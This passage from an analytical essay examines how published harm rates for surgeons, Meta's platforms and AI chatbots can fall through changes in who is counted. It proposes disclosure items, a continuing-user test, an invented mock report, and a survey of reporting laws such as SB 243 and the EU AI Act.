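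The report cards did some good. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues also caution that they measured only the first few years, and that hospitals might improve their care over a longer period.

### The dispute over risk adjustment

Both states adjusted their published death rates for how ill the patients were, but Dranove and colleagues explain why this might not have removed the reward for avoiding risky cases. Surgeons can see things about patients that the data don't record. If two patients both have diabetes on paper, the surgeon can see which one is frailer and decline that one. A weak surgeon also has a reason to prefer healthy patients, because almost any surgeon gets good results with them, which makes the weakness harder to see. And even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky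 deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a public ranking, especially a surgeon who performs few operations.

Other researchers had credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care. One of those studies found that the 30-day death rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall when they looked only at bypass patients, but they attribute it to the change in who had the surgery. In one survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Some other surveys found little effect on decisions.

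The earlier studies couldn't have detected harm to people whom surgeons turned away, because those people weren't in the data. That is a strong reason to prefer the wider comparison. But only two states had these report cards, so something else that happened there could explain part of the result. When Dranove and colleagues compared those two states only with the three neighbouring states, the rise in hospital costs was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

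Publicity also seems to matter. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) discusses a later study by Chen and Meinecke and concludes that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public can see them.

Schools can raise their average test marks in a similar way. If 100 pupils would average 60 marks on a test, excluding ten who would score 30 raises the average to about 63. Dranove and colleagues note that school report cards raise the same issues as report cards for surgeons, but they didn't study schools.

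### Meta's measure of harmful content

A company can also improve its figure by changing what counts as harm. Meta publishes estimates of "prevalence", or how much of the content on Facebook and Instagram breaks its rules. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside assessor's opinion that, judged against specified criteria, the figures in its enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects". Such an opinion can confirm that a company followed its stated method, but not that its rules cover everything that hurts people.

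In January 2025, Meta announced changes intended to allow more speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that the prevalence of violating content had stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. But if a company permits posts it used to ban, those posts no longer count as violations, even though people still see them. A stable figure after a rule change is hard to interpret unless the company also calculates it under the old rules.

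US states took Meta to trial in August 2026 over alleged harm to children. The California Attorney General accused the company of misleading users and their families about how severe the risks were. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta denied the allegations and agreed within ten days to pay up to $17.1 billion. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, told them that the level of harm "cannot be what Meta says it is". He wants someone independent to measure what young people experience.

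This dispute is about who defines and measures harm. It provides no evidence that Meta attracted safer users to lower an average.

### Whether AI developers could select their users

The surgery study doesn't show that AI developers select users either. A surgeon examines each patient before deciding whether to operate, whereas a chatbot company lets almost anyone sign up and knows little about them. But the company can influence who its users are by setting age limits, banning accounts, choosing which countries to launch in and selling to employers instead of individuals.

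The incentive is probably weak now because few developers publish harm rates. It would become stronger if a regulator ranked chatbots by a single rate. Developers of small products would then share surgeons' worry that a few unlucky cases could move them far down a ranking.

Unlike a heart patient, who may die without surgery, a 13-year-old who can't open a chatbot account may be better off. A developer may therefore have good reasons to exclude some people, but its report should disclose the exclusion so that readers don't mistake it for an improvement in how the chatbot treats everyone else.

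Dilution can also happen without anyone intending it, so a report should guard against it whatever the developer's motives.

### What to publish

Each item in this table prevents a specific mistake.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Harm rate and harm count together | The developer can cite whichever one improved |
| Exact denominator | The rate falls because the developer counts more people as users |
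| Rate for continuing users in both periods | Newcomers lower the average and readers can't tell |
| Size and harm rate of each newcomer group | Readers can't see who joined, or whom the developer stopped admitting |
| Split of the change in the average | A small improvement looks like a large one |
| Results for the worst-affected groups | A small group gets worse while the average improves |
| Detector accuracy in each language | Harm seems to disappear because the detector misses it |
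| Unchanged definitions, or recalculated past figures | The rate falls because fewer things count as harm |
| Number of people who left or were banned, and their earlier rate | Harmed people leave and take the harm out of the figures |

The report should define its denominator more precisely than "weekly users". Suppose a chatbot has 800 million account holders, of whom 1.2 million show signs of distress, and 100 million visitors who never log in. If the developer adds the visitors to its user total but doesn't scan their conversations, its reported rate drops from 0.15% to 0.133%. The report should specify whether the total includes such visitors, people using the chatbot through an employer, and people using it inside another company's app. It should also state the length of the period, and compare the same weeks of each year in case distress varies with the seasons.

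Harm to people who don't use the product belongs in a separate count, because the number of users is the wrong denominator for it. For deliberate misuse, the number of attempts is a better one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose estimating expected harm for each type of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

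Suppose criminals use an AI system to attempt one type of fraud 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs victims $5,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If the success rate halves while attempts triple, the expected harm rises to $1.5 million, but a developer that published only the success rate would seem to be making progress. Adding millions of users who never attempt fraud doesn't change the number of attempts, the success rate or the loss per success.

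The report should also not overstate its figures. Yu and colleagues recommend calling test results an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, since a test measures how a model responded to particular prompts. Of the 210 safety tests they reviewed, only about a third documented their blind spots. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines. A developer's report could easily do better by listing the harms it doesn't measure and explaining how it separates mild harms from severe ones.

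In their surgery study, Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards might work better if they covered everyone with an illness, not only those who had an operation. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to count harm to everyone who was a user at the start of the period, including people who later left or whom the developer banned.

### Removing the newcomers

Before claiming an improvement, a developer should check that the harm rate also fell among users who were present in both periods. If the overall rate fell but theirs didn't, the fall is explained by new users joining or other users leaving.

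Outsiders usually can't do this for themselves. If all they know is the number of users and the overall rate, they can only work out the worst case for existing users, in which the newcomers are completely unaffected:

highest possible rate for existing users = new overall rate × (existing users + newcomers) / existing users

For example, suppose a developer had 800 million users with a harm rate of 0.15%, and now has one billion with a rate of 0.122%. If nobody left and none of the new users were harmed, the existing users' rate would be 0.122% × 1.25, or 0.1525%. So the existing users might be slightly worse off even though the published rate fell by almost a fifth.

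Some users may have recovered on their own, so passing the test doesn't prove that the developer caused the improvement. A developer that wants credit for a new model should also report the model's results on a fixed test set.

The test can also be too strict, because protections introduced only for new accounts can't help continuing users. A developer that introduces such protections should compare this year's new users with last year's after the same length of time on the product, and claim an improvement only for new accounts.

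### A short mock report

In this invented report, 800 million people used a chatbot in both periods and nobody left. Their harm rate fell from 0.15% to 0.14%. Another 200 million people joined, with a harm rate of 0.05%. The developer also reports separately on people who were under 18 at the start of the second period.

| Group | Users | Affected before | Rate before | Affected after | Rate after |
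|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing users | 800 million | 1.20 million | 0.150% | 1.12 million | 0.140% |
| Continuing users under 18 | 20 million | 80,000 | 0.40% | 88,000 | 0.44% |
| Newcomers | 200 million | | | 100,000 | 0.050% |
| Newcomers under 18 | 10 million | | | 24,000 | 0.24% |
| Everyone | 800 million, then 1 billion | 1.20 million | 0.150% | 1.22 million | 0.122% |

As in the earlier example with these rates, continuing users account for 0.010 points of the 0.028-point fall in the overall rate, and newcomers for the rest. The removal test supports a much smaller claim than the headline suggests, because the rate for continuing users fell by 7%, while the overall rate fell by 19%. The number of affected people rose by 20,000.

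The overall rate for under-18s fell from 0.40% to 0.37%, with 112,000 of the 30 million under-18s now using the chatbot affected. This fall would make it easy to miss that the rate among those who were already using it rose from 0.40% to 0.44%. The developer should therefore apply the removal test within each vulnerable group too.

An honest summary might read: "Among people who used our chatbot in both periods, the share showing signs of distress fell by 7%. Among those under 18, it rose by 10%. In total, 20,000 more people showed signs of distress than before, because we have more users."

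The detector's accuracy could change these results. If it finds 80% of affected continuing users but only 50% of affected newcomers, then, ignoring false alarms, the true number of affected people would have risen from 1.5 million to 1.6 million, an increase of 100,000 instead of 20,000. The true rate would have fallen from 0.188% to 0.160%, a 15% drop.

The improvement among continuing users is also small enough for a detection problem to explain most of it. If the detector's recall had slipped from 80% to 75% between the two periods, their measured harm rate would have fallen by about 6% even if the true rate had stayed the same. The developer should check for this before publishing, for example by running the detector on the same set of labelled conversations in both periods.

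### What the law requires

The law closest to this subject is California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which covers companion chatbots. From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). They must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, in the previous calendar year, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The Office will publish the data.

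This figure counts notifications, so one person who receives 20 referrals adds as much as 20 people who receive one each. It may also rise for good reasons, because an operator will make more referrals if its detector improves or its chatbot starts offering help earlier. The operator with the lowest count might have the safest users, the fewest users or the worst detector.

The report can't include a denominator, because under the law it "shall include only" the listed items. An operator could still publish its number of users elsewhere. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the results are not among the listed items.

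An earlier version of the bill would have required more. According to the California Legislature's analysis, operators would have had to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how many times the chatbot itself brought up the subject, and independent auditors would have checked whether operators complied. The second count would have been especially useful because it concerns the chatbot's own behaviour, but neither count would have come with a rate.

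Laws on the most capable AI models require reports of individual incidents. According to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers, a trade news site, California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Anterola and colleagues write that both laws aim to prevent catastrophes, meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. That focus suits a cyberattack or a biological weapon better than a small risk spread over hundreds of millions of separate conversations.

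Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, has requirements closer to some of the items in the table. Very large platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU and report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's official languages. A chatbot's provider has these duties only if the chatbot falls under that law.

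| Law | What the company must report | Count or rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Crisis referrals each year | A count, but of referrals |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents | Neither |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents | Neither |
| AI Act (EU), Article 55 | Serious incidents | Neither |

A regulator could count the incident reports, but the count would include only events serious enough to report. None of these provisions requires a developer to report a harm rate, so they create no reason to dilute one. If a developer volunteers a rate, they also don't require it to show what happened to its existing users.

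### Privacy

A developer can separate newcomers from continuing users by the date each account opened, which it already knows. Each week it could count the affected users by the month they joined, keep the totals and delete the link to individual accounts, so it wouldn't need a long record of anyone's distress.

This method removes newcomers from the trend, but it can't show whether distressed people were more likely to leave. To find out, the developer would have to keep a list of users who had shown signs of distress until it could see who came back. Many people would reasonably object to a company keeping such a list. The developer could limit the list to a small random sample of accounts and delete it after a few months. Alternatively, it could leave out the effect of departures and warn readers that it might be large.

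Reports on vulnerable groups could also reveal who is in them, for example when a report counts only three people in a small town. The developer can merge groups until each is large enough to protect its members' privacy. Developers of chatbots with hundreds of millions of users will rarely need to do this for broad groups such as under-18s.

### Trade secrets

Developers may not want competitors to know how many people joined or from where. Withholding the number of newcomers isn't enough to hide it, because anyone can calculate their share from the three current rates:

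newcomers' share = (continuing users' rate − overall rate) / (continuing users' rate − newcomers' rate)

In the mock report, the newcomers' share is (0.140 − 0.122) / (0.140 − 0.050), or 20%. A developer with a good reason to keep this share secret can also leave out the newcomers' rate and still publish the rate for continuing users in both periods. Readers need only those two rates to apply the removal test, so keeping growth secret is a poor reason to withhold them.

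An independent auditor could check the rest, and the Meta settlement provides a model. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an auditor will have access to relevant company data, systems and staff, report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries of its findings. Most of the obligations last ten years. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), the settlement also forbids Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features, and Meta intends to share data with an independent research foundation.

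Auditing has limits. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, although Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told them that the states will apparently have to keep the full audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. For AI, an auditor could keep detailed user numbers confidential, but the rates for continuing users and the worst-affected groups should be public.

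### Small samples and cost

A small developer may not be able to tell whether it has improved. If its harm rate fell from 0.15% to 0.14%, it would need roughly 1.2 million users in each period to distinguish the fall from chance. With 50,000 users, it would expect about 75 affected people before the fall and 70 after, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. It should publish its counts and combine several periods before claiming a trend.

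By the same calculation, a large developer with 800 million users could detect the fall among continuing users from a random sample of 1.2 million, or about one user in 700. Sharma and colleagues have already analysed a similar number of Claude conversations. The developer would need additional samples for small groups.

Measuring the detector's accuracy would take more work. If the true rate is 0.15% and the detector catches 80% of affected users, it misses 0.03% of all users. Reviewers would have to check about 100,000 unflagged users to find 30 missed ones, and repeat this for every language. A developer could start with its ten most common languages and use translated test conversations for the others, though these may not resemble the way people write about distress.

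Most of the other items take little extra work once the developer has a working detector. For example, OpenAI could repeat its estimate for suicidal planning with the same detector and group the results by when each account was opened.
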